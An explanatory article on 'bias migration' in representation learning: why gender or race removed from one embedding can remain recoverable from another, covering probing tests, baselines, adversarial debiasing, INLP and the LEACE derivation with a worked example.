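# Bias migration in representation learning: why a sensitive attribute removed from one embedding can remain recoverable from another

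## What it means for a removed attribute to turn up elsewhere

In representation learning, a machine learning model learns to turn raw inputs, such as photographs, recordings or sentences, into vectors of numbers, called embeddings, that later computations can use. Embeddings tend to encode personal characteristics of the people behind the data, such as gender or race, even when the task doesn't require them. Developers concerned about discrimination or privacy have devised many ways to remove these characteristics. Bias migration is a loose and recent term for what sometimes happens after such a removal, when the characteristic is hard to recover from one embedding but can still be recovered from another layer or embedding of the same model.

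*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) shows the pattern in photographs of celebrities. The researchers took image features from CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI trained on pictures and captions, and left CLIP unchanged. On top of it they trained a small network to label each face, with separate versions for smiling, youth, high cheekbones and wavy hair. The network turns each photograph into 256 numbers, which a learned mask divides into a "Fair Space" and a "Sensitive Space". Only the Fair Space feeds the classifier, while the training objective pushes the Sensitive Space to depend on gender. The researchers then froze the network and trained new classifiers to predict gender from each part. Logistic regression scored between 50 and 64 percent on the Fair Space, depending on the task, and about 99 percent on the Sensitive Space, where chance is 50 percent for both.

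Gender remained in the neighbouring coordinates of the same vector, but someone who ran only the Fair Space test would conclude that it was gone or nearly gone. Shkabrii and colleagues designed the model to work this way, and they warn that anyone who must keep the attribute private should protect the model's parameters. The good result on the Fair Space also depends on the choice of test, since a small neural network used in place of the logistic regression recovered gender from it with 89 to 97 percent accuracy.

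### Terms and definitions

A neural network computes in steps called layers. The numbers each layer outputs are an embedding of the input, written Z, so one model has many embeddings. The sensitive attribute, written A, is the personal characteristic that the developers don't want an embedding to reveal. A probe is a separate classifier trained on a frozen embedding to predict A.

Leakage is how much better a probe predicts A with the embedding than one could without it. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) built a speech model with a branch meant to hold demographic information, and a probe predicted gender from that branch with roughly 70 percent accuracy. About 80 percent of their speakers were men, so always answering "male" would have done better on recordings with the same split. Shkabrii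 and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each group. With two groups, guessing scores 50 percent on this measure, whatever the group sizes.

A claim that the attribute is gone can rest on quite different conditions. The strictest of the usual ones is marginal invariance, under which the embedding has the same distribution in every group:

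p(z | a) = p(z) for every group a, or Z ⊥ A.

Conditional invariance asks for equal distributions only among cases with the same outcome Y, such as patients who all have the disease:

p(z | y, a) = p(z | y) for every group a and outcome y, or Z ⊥ A | Y.

Linear guardedness concerns a restricted class of predictors. No linear predictor of the attribute does better than a constant guess:

min over w, b of E[L(w·Z + b, A)] = min over b of E[L(b, A)],

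where L is a prediction loss such as cross-entropy, the quantity that logistic regression minimises.

Marginal invariance implies linear guardedness, because no predictor can infer the group from an embedding that has the same distribution in every group. The converse is false, because an embedding can defeat every linear probe and still carry information that a more flexible probe can recover. The criteria used in practice are looser still. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, edited a language model's embeddings until the accuracy of the last linear classifier they trained came within one point of always guessing the most common label. This only approximates linear guardedness, as measured on a particular dataset.

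Conditional invariance can hold while marginal invariance fails. Suppose that 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group have the outcome Y, and that the embedding is a single number equal to Y. Everyone with the same outcome has the same embedding, so conditional invariance is perfect. Yet if we guess the higher-rate group when the number is 1 and the lower-rate group when it is 0, we are right 70 percent of the time. If we then drop cases from the test set until both groups have the outcome equally often, the same rule is right only 50 percent of the time, although the model is unchanged. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, make the general point that whether a probe can recover the attribute depends on the evaluation data and is "not a property of the model alone". The opposite mismatch also occurs, when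 an overall test misses leakage within each outcome group.

### Persistence, recovery and relocation

When a probe finds the attribute in a second embedding, there are three possible explanations. The second embedding may have held the attribute all along, unaffected by the edit (persistence). Later layers may have rebuilt it from whatever the edit left (recovery). Or training may have moved it there (relocation). These are working labels, not established terms, but the distinction matters because each case needs a different fix. Persistence calls for another edit at the second embedding, recovery for a stronger edit or one that covers more of the network, and relocation for a change to the training.

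Suppose a sensitive attribute A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an embedding is a single number, A plus standard normal noise. The best guess at A is the sign of the number. This guess is wrong only when the noise exceeds 1 in the direction opposite A, which happens 16 percent of the time, so a probe predicts A with 84 percent accuracy. Suppose an edit then lowers the probe's accuracy on this embedding to 50 percent. The question is how accurately a probe can still predict A from another embedding.

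| Case | Edited embedding, before | Edited embedding, after | Other embedding, before | Other embedding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 84% | 50% | 84% | 84% |
| Recovery (other embedding is two layers later) | 84% | 50% | 84% | 80% |
| Relocation | 84% | 50% | 50% | 84% |

Persistence and relocation end with the same pair of numbers, 50 and 84, so a researcher who probes only the finished model cannot tell whether the attribute moved. Showing that it moved requires measurements at both places, before and after the removal.

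The celebrity-photograph experiment lacks two of the four numbers because Shkabrii and colleagues probed the Fair Space and the Sensitive Space after training but did not probe the coordinates of either beforehand. Their training objective rewards dependence between the Sensitive Space and gender, which encourages gender information to move there. But their mask also assigns a coordinate to the Sensitive Space when its values vary less within a gender than within a class of the task, so a coordinate that already carried gender could simply be relabelled. Gender information was plentiful from the start. In a comparable network that they trained on the same CLIP features without any fairness terms, a linear probe predicted gender from the full embedding with 98 to 99 percent accuracy.

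Their results for a ResNet-18, a smaller image network, come closer to suggesting relocation. A linear probe recovered gender from the full embedding with 85.7 percent accuracy when the network was trained without the fairness terms and 94.8 percent when it was trained with them. The probe also reached 94.8 percent on the Sensitive Space alone. However, these are two separately trained networks, so comparing them can't show which coordinates gained information about gender. The Fair Space leaked gender too, at 88.2 percent, more than the full embedding of the network trained without the fairness terms. Yet the gap between men and women in how often the classifier, whose task was to predict attractiveness, answered "attractive" fell from 52.8 points to 18.3, so an embedding can evidently leak more while the decisions become less unequal.

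### The data processing argument

If a layer is marginally invariant to a sensitive attribute, the attribute cannot be recovered from a later layer computed only from that one.

Suppose Z is independent of A, and a later layer computes W = f(Z) from Z alone. Take any probe on W. Applying f and then that probe gives a probe on Z with exactly the same accuracy. No probe on Z beats a constant guess, so no probe on W does either. Random noise that has nothing to do with A can enter the computation without changing the conclusion. Information theory has a more general form of this, the data processing inequality:

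I(W; A) ≤ I(Z; A),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another that is zero exactly when the two are independent. Each step of processing can lose information about A or keep it, and can never add any. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, state the consequence for fairness: if any one layer is independent of the sensitive attribute, the network's output is independent of it as well. This is a large part of the appeal of editing embeddings, since a single successful edit would cover every decision that anyone later computes from the result.

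By the same argument, if a probe finds attribute A in a later layer, either Z was not independent of A or information about A reached that layer by a path that bypasses the edit.

The 50 and 80 percent in the recovery row of the table could arise if the edited embedding retains two numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, whose product equals A in 80 percent of cases. Neither number alone predicts A better than chance, and a logistic regression on the pair finds no useful weights and scores 50 percent. If the next layers compute the product, the same kind of probe scores 80 percent. The best possible accuracy was 80 percent both before and after those layers, and the increase was in the accuracy of one family of probes. The data processing argument applies to a probe result of 50 percent only if no other probe could have done better, and no finite set of probes can establish that.

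The other explanation is a path around the edit, which is common in modern networks. Many have skip connections, which add the input of a short block of layers to the block's output, so an edit made inside the block leaves that route open. In a language model, the "embedding" at a given layer is really a set of vectors, one for each word or word fragment, and the next layer combines them. The argument then requires the whole set taken together to be independent of A, since two vectors that are each uninformative can reveal the attribute jointly, as the two numbers above do. Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech (a grammatical property, such as noun or verb, not a sensitive attribute) from one layer of BERT, a language model from Google, and trained probes on the layers after it. In many cases, the probes recovered much of it. The edit removed only what linear classifiers could find,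 and it left unchanged the special tokens that BERT adds at the boundaries of a text, so either or both explanations could account for the result.

Relocation is also compatible with the argument. Two branches of a network both start from the input, and a photograph that shows a person's gender still shows it after one branch's embedding is edited. Training can make a branch that previously ignored gender extract it from the photograph, without taking any of it from the edited embedding. "Moved" is shorthand for gender becoming less recoverable from one embedding and more recoverable from another.

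Cerrato and colleagues, by contrast, give a reason to expect an attribute to persist by default. They prove that if every layer is deterministic and one-to-one, so that different inputs always get different embeddings, then I(Z; A) at every layer equals the mutual information between the raw input and A. They acknowledge that the theorem does not cover networks that add randomness or use the common ReLU activation function, which sets all negative numbers to zero, and that computers store numbers with finite precision. The theorem is stated for one-to-one activation functions, but its proof also needs weights that keep different inputs apart. An edit that projects a direction out of the embedding space breaks this condition, because it merges any two points that differ only along that direction. The theorem therefore does not rule out deliberate erasure, but it gives a reason to doubt that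 depth or compression alone will remove an attribute.

### Status of the term

"Bias migration" has no agreed definition, and it is not established who coined the term. In *UGID*, Ding, Yao and colleagues (2026) use it more narrowly than the definition above. They found that constraining a language model's attention, the mechanism that routes information between words, reduced measured gender bias in the small model GPT-2 but had much less effect in the larger LLaMA-3-8B. They conclude that bias migrates from attention into the hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer.

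Ding and colleagues measured bias in the model's output and the distance between its hidden states for paired prompts that differ only in a word such as "he" or "she". They did not probe for gender before and after debiasing both where it was removed and where it might have moved. In the version of their LLaMA-3 model with every constraint except the one on hidden states, the distance fell from about 5.2 to 0.65. If bias had moved into the hidden states, we would expect the distance to rise. The weaker effect in the larger model is equally consistent with bias staying where it was, and Ding and colleagues write that the feed-forward parts of the network also encode bias.

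Other authors use related terms, sometimes with different meanings, for bias that appears somewhere new. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) uses "spill over" for cases where an intervention aimed at one kind of bias worsens another. Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Knock-on Effects of Bias Mitigation*, describe "waterfall" effects, in which mitigating bias in one place may bring it out elsewhere. Both terms can apply even when the same attribute cannot be recovered from a second embedding.

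Researchers usually describe this phenomenon in plainer terms than "bias migration". Olijslager and colleagues write about demographic leakage, Elazar and colleagues about property recovery, and Shkabrii and colleagues about residual sensitive information. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) describes attributes as "recoverable" by a classifier trained after adversarial debiasing. This method trains the encoder so that a classifier learning alongside it fails to predict the attribute. Searching for these terms will turn up far more work on the subject than searching for "bias migration".

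## Measuring leakage with probing classifiers

A leakage test scores a probe on people who played no part in its training. The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the model, including any removal step, so that nothing in it can adapt to the probe.
2. Run the inputs through the model and save the embedding in the exact form that later computations receive.
3. Divide the people, not the individual inputs, into training, validation and test sets.
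4. Train new probes on the training set and choose their settings on the validation set.
5. Score the probes on the test set and compare the result with the best score possible without the embedding.
6. Repeat the test with different random seeds.

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, to summarise hospital stays, and tested whether its embeddings of the clinical notes reveal the race in the patient's health record. They put each patient in only one of the training, validation and test sets, then sampled equal numbers from five race groups, which left 20,000, 2,500 and 2,500 records respectively. Random guessing would therefore be 20 percent accurate. Their probes were a logistic regression and a two-layer neural network, both separate from the classifier they had used to train the attribute out of the model.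 They chose between versions of the model using only the validation set, so the choice could not bias the test score.

The split by person matters because a probe tested on people from its training data can identify them and reuse their labels. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) make this point in *TEMPER* about face recognition, where the embedding is meant to identify people. If the embedding determines who someone is, and that person's gender label is fixed, it also determines the label. No removal method can prevent this without damaging recognition, so they measure leakage only on people who are absent from the attacker's training data.

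Retraining the probe with different seeds shows how much the score depends on the probe's random starting weights, while retraining the model with different seeds shows whether the removal works reliably or worked once by chance. When Öztürk and colleagues retrained four versions of their method with three seeds each, leakage varied by at most 0.8 points. The choice of people in the test set adds further uncertainty, and a thousand photographs of fifty people count as closer to fifty observations than to a thousand.

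### Scores and baselines

As with the speech model whose speakers were mostly men, a probe's accuracy means little unless it beats the majority baseline, the score for always naming the larger group. Researchers can balance the test set, as Liu and colleagues did, or they can report balanced accuracy or the AUROC. The AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, whatever the group sizes.

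These measures can give conflicting results for the same embedding. Suppose that 80 percent of people are men and that the embedding is a single number, normally distributed within each group with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.25 for men and −0.25 for women. The probe with the highest possible accuracy classifies almost everyone as a man. Its accuracy is 80.0 percent, the same as the majority baseline, and its balanced accuracy is 50.2 percent. Yet its AUROC is 0.64, because men still tend to score higher than women. Retraining the probe with more weight on women raises its balanced accuracy to 60 percent.

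A probe can score near 50 percent balanced accuracy just because its cut-off is in the wrong place, even when the attribute is recoverable. Researchers who report balanced accuracy should also weight the groups equally in training, and the AUROC is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe, such as logistic regression, tests only for linear guardedness. Öztürk and colleagues applied LEACE, a method that removes only what linear classifiers can use, to face embeddings. Logistic regression predicted gender with 65.1 percent balanced accuracy before the removal and 48.0 percent after it. A neural network with four hidden layers scored 95.8 percent before and 96.0 percent after, so a test with logistic regression alone would have missed the gender information that remained.

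A larger probe is not always stronger, since it can overfit or train badly. In one of their experiments, the embeddings were clustered around a common direction, and a deep network assigned every image to the majority group. They had trained the network without standardising the inputs (subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation) and without weighting the groups. They now do both for every neural and logistic-regression attacker. It is sensible to try several probe sizes and keep the one that performs best on the validation set.

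### Control tasks

The opposite worry is that a powerful probe succeeds by memorising, whatever the embedding represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using the language model ELMo. A probe can identify parts of speech from ELMo's embeddings with about 97 percent accuracy, but it could do this by recognising individual words and memorising the usual answer for each. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, and trained the same probe on these labels. A probe can succeed on this control task only by memorising. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

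A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help.

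Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer. Similarly, when researchers compare leakage from two embeddings of one model, the embedding that identifies individuals better may seem to leak more if some people are in both the training and test sets.

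In a leakage test, we can give each person, rather than each word, a random label and train the probe to predict it. If no person appears in both the training and test sets, the probe should score at chance on the test set, because it cannot predict random labels for new people. A higher score means that some people are in both sets, perhaps as duplicates.

Beyond that check, selectivity matters less here than it did for Hewitt and Liang. They wanted to know what ELMo represents, which is hard to tell when the probe learns much of the task itself. The purpose of a leakage test is to find out whether anyone could recover the attribute, and a powerful probe that predicts it for new people has recovered it, however much the probe had to learn.

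Selectivity is also an imperfect measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorisation and does not resemble natural language, because it gives each word a single label, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the embeddings come from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the embedding as well as the probe.

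A simpler control is to shuffle the real labels and retrain the probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this with ten shufflings across three model seeds. On a task where guessing scores 50 percent, the control probes averaged between 49.8 and 50.2 percent, while probes trained on the real labels scored above 99.9 percent.

Researchers can also restrict the shuffling to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success or failure from a language model's hidden states. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could have predicted well from position alone. For the controls, the paper therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still had a higher AUROC than the controls, by 0.284 on average for one model and 0.263 for another. Someone testing for race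 in hospital data could likewise shuffle race labels only within each hospital, to check whether the probe relies on more than differences between hospitals.

### Why the training adversary cannot serve as the test

Adversarial debiasing trains a network against a classifier, the adversary, that tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the network's embedding. The adversary's failure is not enough to show that the attribute is gone, because a new classifier may still recover it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0 percent, where chance is 50. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, and it reached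 56.0 percent.

The adversary and the network train together, so the network only has to defeat the current version of the adversary. In the earlier example, the embedding is one number, A plus noise, and the best guess of A is right 84 percent of the time. An adversary trained on this embedding learns to predict +1 when the number is positive. If the network then adds 10 to everyone's number, the adversary predicts +1 for everyone and scores 50 percent until it learns a new threshold. The embedding still contains as much information about A as before, so a new probe would again score 84 percent.

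Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the network and its adversary had overfitted, removing the attributes from the training tweets but not from others. They trained new classifiers on 90 percent of the training tweets and tested them on the rest, and the classifiers could still recover the attributes. They also tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. With five adversaries, the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race fell to 54.8 percent, but no variant removed every attribute completely.

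Öztürk and colleagues found a similar gap in a variant of their method. The classifier used in training predicted gender with at most 51.8 percent balanced accuracy, while a separately trained network scored at least 62.2 percent. Part of this gap may come from random noise, which was added to the embedding for the training classifier but not for the separate network.

### Probe performance as a lower bound

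Even a well-trained, independent probe can show that an attribute is present, but not that it is absent. This follows from an information-theoretic argument that *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) applies to adversarial methods.

Let r(a | z) be the probability that a probe gives to group a after seeing embedding z. Its expected cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

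E[−log r(A | Z)] = H(A | Z) + E[KL(p(A | Z) ‖ r(A | Z))].

H(A | Z) is the uncertainty about the attribute that remains for someone who knows the embedding and makes the best possible use of it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The probe's loss is therefore at least H(A | Z). Mutual information is I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A | Z), where H(A) is the uncertainty about the attribute without the embedding, so

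I(Z; A) ≥ H(A) − E[−log r(A | Z)].

With two equally large groups, H(A) is 1 bit. If a probe's expected loss on new people is 0.9 bits, the embedding carries at least 0.1 bits about the attribute. If the loss is 1 bit, this lower bound is zero, which holds for every embedding. The two random signs from the data processing example, whose product equals A in 80 percent of cases, carry 0.28 bits about A, but a logistic regression on them would give a bound of zero. In practice the loss is estimated from a finite test set, so the bound has a margin of error.

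Gupta and colleagues point out that adversarial training reduces only the adversary's lower bound on the mutual information. The true mutual information can stay far above that bound.

Rescaling embeddings can expose leakage that a probe would otherwise miss. The developers of two adversarial methods, MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting, had reported near-perfect invariance on a dataset of census records, where the task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 and the sensitive attribute was gender. A new probe with the adversary's own architecture, a single hidden layer of 50 units, could not predict gender from the embeddings at all. Standardising the embeddings let the same kind of probe predict gender easily, with accuracy well above the roughly 68 percent that comes from always guessing the more common gender. Adding batch normalisation, a similar rescaling step, to the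 adversary during training made little difference.

Standardising is reversible, so it can't add information about gender. The embeddings already contained that information, and the first probe had failed to learn it. This failure is more troubling than using too simple a probe, because the architecture was adequate and the result depended on a routine preprocessing step.

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* gives a recent case in which a probe much simpler than the adversary was enough to detect leakage. The model predicted the age of mice from gene activity, while an adversary tried to predict sex, tissue, measurement platform and source dataset from the embedding. The adversary was a multi-layer network, and the researchers updated it five times per training step to keep it strong. As training went on, its predictions became less correlated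 with the true attributes. A separate logistic regression on the frozen embeddings still predicted those attributes considerably better than a shuffled-label baseline. Its balanced accuracy mostly fell as the researchers increased the adversary's weight, though not steadily. Only sex is a sensitive attribute in the sense used here, but the test works the same way for the other three.

### Scoring by the strongest of several attackers

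Since each probe gives a lower bound, the highest bound is the most informative. Öztürk and colleagues define leakage as the best balanced accuracy among four kinds of attacker: logistic regression, a deep neural network, a nearest-neighbour vote and a support vector classifier with a curved boundary. Taking the best of several noisy scores raises the result slightly, so they count anything up to 52.5 percent as near chance for gender.

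They compared their method, TEMPER, with earlier ones on the same face embeddings. They trained all the methods and attackers on one collection of photographs and tested gender leakage on people from another. They also measured how well each edited embedding still recognised faces, because an embedding that is the same for everybody leaks nothing but can't tell people apart. For this they used the true match rate, the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts when it wrongly accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people. With no gender information removed, gender leakage was 96.0 percent and the match rate was 97.6 percent. The table gives each method's best match rate at two levels of leakage.

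| Method | What it does | Match rate at gender leakage up to 52.5% | Match rate at gender leakage up to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE, INLP | Remove what linear classifiers use | Never this low | Never this low |
| SensitiveNets, PASS | Train against attribute classifiers | Never this low | Never this low |
| PFRNet | Matches summary statistics across groups | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DVPF (public code) | Limits information about the attribute | 8.2% | 32.7% |
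| Multi-IVE | Drops the components that best predict gender | 15.7% | 68.8% |
| PE-MIU | Shuffles blocks of the embedding | 64.7% | 87.9% |
| FaRM | Spreads out the embeddings within each group | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Principal components only | Drops dimensions without using gender labels | 5.1% | 82.3% |
| TEMPER | Trains a linear map against a classifier | 82.4% | 94.2% |

The row for principal components provides a baseline for the removal methods. This technique keeps the few directions in which faces vary most, without regard to gender, yet at the 60 percent level it outperforms most of the methods designed to remove gender. A drop in leakage may therefore result simply from a smaller embedding, which researchers can check by shrinking the original embedding to the same size.

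The PE-MIU figures depend heavily on the attacker because the method hides information by shuffling blocks, without removing any of it. With larger blocks, an attacker that first worked out their order brought leakage back to within 11 percent of its original level.

### The dispute over test splits

Elazar and Goldberg's result led to a dispute about which data to test a probe on. Besides race, they tested gender and age, using up to a thousand tweets from each of 436 people. They trained the network to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. After adversarial training, new classifiers predicted gender with 58.5 percent accuracy and age with 57.3 percent, down from 60.1 and 59.4.

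In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) noted that the training and development tweets were random subsamples of one collection. With so few authors, many of the same people were almost certainly in both. The researchers repeated the gender and age experiments with test authors who were absent from the training data. They also applied the same probes, without retraining, to texts from other sources. The table gives the probes' accuracy for networks trained with and without an adversary, where chance is 50 percent.

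| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other authors, same collection | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| New tweets by 100 authors | not tested | not tested | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Tweets from another dataset | not tested | not tested | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
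| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

After adversarial training, the probes still beat chance by a statistically significant margin on new writers from the same collection. On data from other collections, they mostly did no better than chance, with age in blogs as the main exception. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned patterns specific to one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new data.

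Despite the results of Barrett and colleagues, the adversary is still an unreliable test of leakage, because its accuracy was near chance on the same data from which a new classifier recovered the attributes. This is true whether or not that classifier works on blogs. We also cannot learn much about adversarial training from their results, because the probes transferred just as badly for the network trained without an adversary, and they say they have not shown whether the method works.

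They also did not retest race, for which Elazar and Goldberg had found the most leakage. On 166,000 further tweets from the race dataset, the new classifier's accuracy rose from 56.0 to 59.7 percent, so that result extended to new samples from the same source. However, an algorithm assigned the race labels in this dataset using the author's location and the words of the tweets, so the classifier may partly have recovered the words used to assign the labels.

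My main doubt about the conclusion concerns the probes that failed on other sources.

A probe trained on tweets can fail on blogs because blog embeddings carry no information about age, or because they carry it in a different form. Only training a new probe on blogs could distinguish these explanations. Retraining can make a large difference, as the face-recognition results show. One version of TEMPER had an ethnicity leakage of 36.2 percent, where chance is 25, when the attackers were trained on a separate collection of photographs. Leakage rose to 53.4 percent when Öztürk and colleagues trained attackers on half of the people in the test collection and tested them on the other half.

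Applying an existing probe to a new data source tests whether the pattern it learned also works there, which matters if an attacker has labels only from the original source. Training a new probe on the new source, with separate people for training and testing, tests whether the attribute is recoverable there at all. A claim that the attribute is gone requires the second test, on data similar to what the model will process in use.

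## Removing the attribute from one embedding, and what each method guarantees

Removal methods differ mainly in which probes they protect against and whether that protection is proven or only tested. Adversarial debiasing trains the encoder, the part of the network that computes the embedding, and its guarantees hold only under conditions that neural networks rarely meet. Linear erasure edits a finished embedding and can guarantee linear guardedness. Nonlinear erasure is meant to achieve marginal invariance, but we usually have to test whether it has.

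### Adversarial debiasing with gradient reversal

Let h be the encoder, c the classifier for the main task and adv the adversary. For an input x with task label y and sensitive attribute a, training has two goals:

adversary: minimise L(adv(h(x)), a)

encoder and classifier: minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), a)

L is the cross-entropy loss, and λ sets how much weight the encoder's training gives to raising the adversary's loss, which the adversary is trained to lower.

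Ganin and Lempitsky found a way to pursue both in one ordinary training run, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). Their aim was to make a model's features look alike across data sources, but the technique works equally well for gender or race. They put a gradient reversal layer, R, between the encoder and the adversary. When the network computes its predictions, the layer does nothing. When the training signal travels back, the layer multiplies it by −λ:

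R(z) = z, dR/dz = −λI.

If increasing one coordinate of the embedding would lower the adversary's loss, ordinary training would push the encoder to increase that coordinate. The reversed signal pushes the encoder to decrease it. The layer reverses only the signal that reaches the encoder, so the adversary's own weights still learn normally. Elazar and Goldberg tried values of λ from 0.5 to 5. Above 5, training became so unstable that accuracy on the main task stayed at chance, 50 percent.

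Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, show that if an optimal adversary's loss is still H(A), then Z and A are independent. This follows because an optimal adversary's loss equals H(A | Z), the lowest loss any adversary can reach. But we have already seen new classifiers succeed where the training adversary failed, so its failure doesn't show that it was optimal. Zhang and colleagues also prove that training which converges will leave the adversary with no advantage, but the proof relies on assumptions about the shape of the loss that they acknowledge most neural networks do not satisfy.

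Their adversary receives the model's prediction, not its embedding, so the guarantee covers only the prediction. In one of their simulations, the model receives the attribute r, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement u that is on average 1 higher when r is 1. After adversarial training, the model's prediction depends on roughly 0.6u − 0.6r. The difference u − r has the same distribution in both groups, so the prediction is independent of r. The model achieves this by using r to subtract the attribute's effect from u, and a probe on the model's inputs would recover r perfectly.

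### Iterative nullspace projection

The other methods leave the encoder alone and edit its output. In iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, the edit proceeds in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights w, to predict the attribute from the embedding.
2. Remove each embedding's component along w, replacing x with x − (w·x / w·w) w.
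3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the most common group.

For an attribute with two groups, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, a set of word vectors, using words with a strong male or female association. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the male-associated words from the female-associated ones fell from 100 to 49.3 percent. A neural network with one hidden layer still scored 85.0 percent, which they expected because they only sought protection against linear classifiers.

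INLP guarantees that the classifiers it has found no longer work. Finding out whether another would succeed takes another round, and repeated rounds can remove many dimensions. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to remove part of speech, with 18 categories, from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier still beat the majority baseline. Their own method needed to remove only 17 dimensions.

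### LEACE: the derivation

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces the rounds with a single formula. It works because an embedding is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average embedding.

To see why, let A be +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the two groups' average embeddings. Suppose first that both averages equal μ. For any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, replacing the predictions within a group by their average cannot increase the expected loss (this is Jensen's inequality). Therefore

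E[L(w·Z + b, A)] ≥ E[L(w·μ + b, A)].

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, so no linear predictor beats the best constant.

Now suppose that the averages differ. Start from the best constant guess, where w = 0, and consider a small change in w. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is −p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋), so a small step in the direction μ₊ − μ₋ lowers the loss, and the embedding is not guarded. Finally,

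Cov(Z, A) = 2p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋),

so equal averages are the same thing as zero covariance between the attribute and every coordinate.

We now want the smallest edit that makes the embedding's covariance with the attribute A zero. Let X be the original embedding, with mean zero and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, and let g = Cov(X, A). The edit subtracts DX for some matrix D, giving Z = X − DX. The covariance of Z with A is g − Dg, so we need Dg = g. Among the matrices that satisfy this, we choose the one that minimizes the average squared change, E‖DX‖².

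Each row of D can be solved separately. Row dᵢ adds dᵢΣdᵢᵀ to the average squared change and must satisfy dᵢg = gᵢ. Minimising with a Lagrange multiplier gives dᵢ = gᵢ gᵀΣ⁻¹ / (gᵀΣ⁻¹g), and stacking the rows gives the edit:

z = x − g (gᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (gᵀΣ⁻¹g).

If x has a nonzero mean, the fraction uses x minus that mean. The quantity gᵀΣ⁻¹x is the best linear prediction of the attribute from x, apart from a constant. LEACE therefore predicts the attribute from the embedding, works out how much of each coordinate follows linearly from that prediction, and subtracts that much. Belrose and colleagues describe the same operation geometrically, as rescaling the embedding so that its variance is equal in every direction, projecting out the part correlated with the attribute, and undoing the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction for a binary attribute.

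### A worked example

Let A be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the embedding have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, with mean zero and

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], g = (1, 0).

Only x₁ is correlated with the attribute, but the two coordinates are correlated with each other. The inverse of Σ is ⅓ [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], so gᵀΣ⁻¹x = (2x₁ − x₂)/3 and gᵀΣ⁻¹g = 2/3. Their ratio is x₁ − x₂/2. Subtracting this from the first coordinate and nothing from the second gives

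(x₁, x₂) → (x₂/2, x₂).

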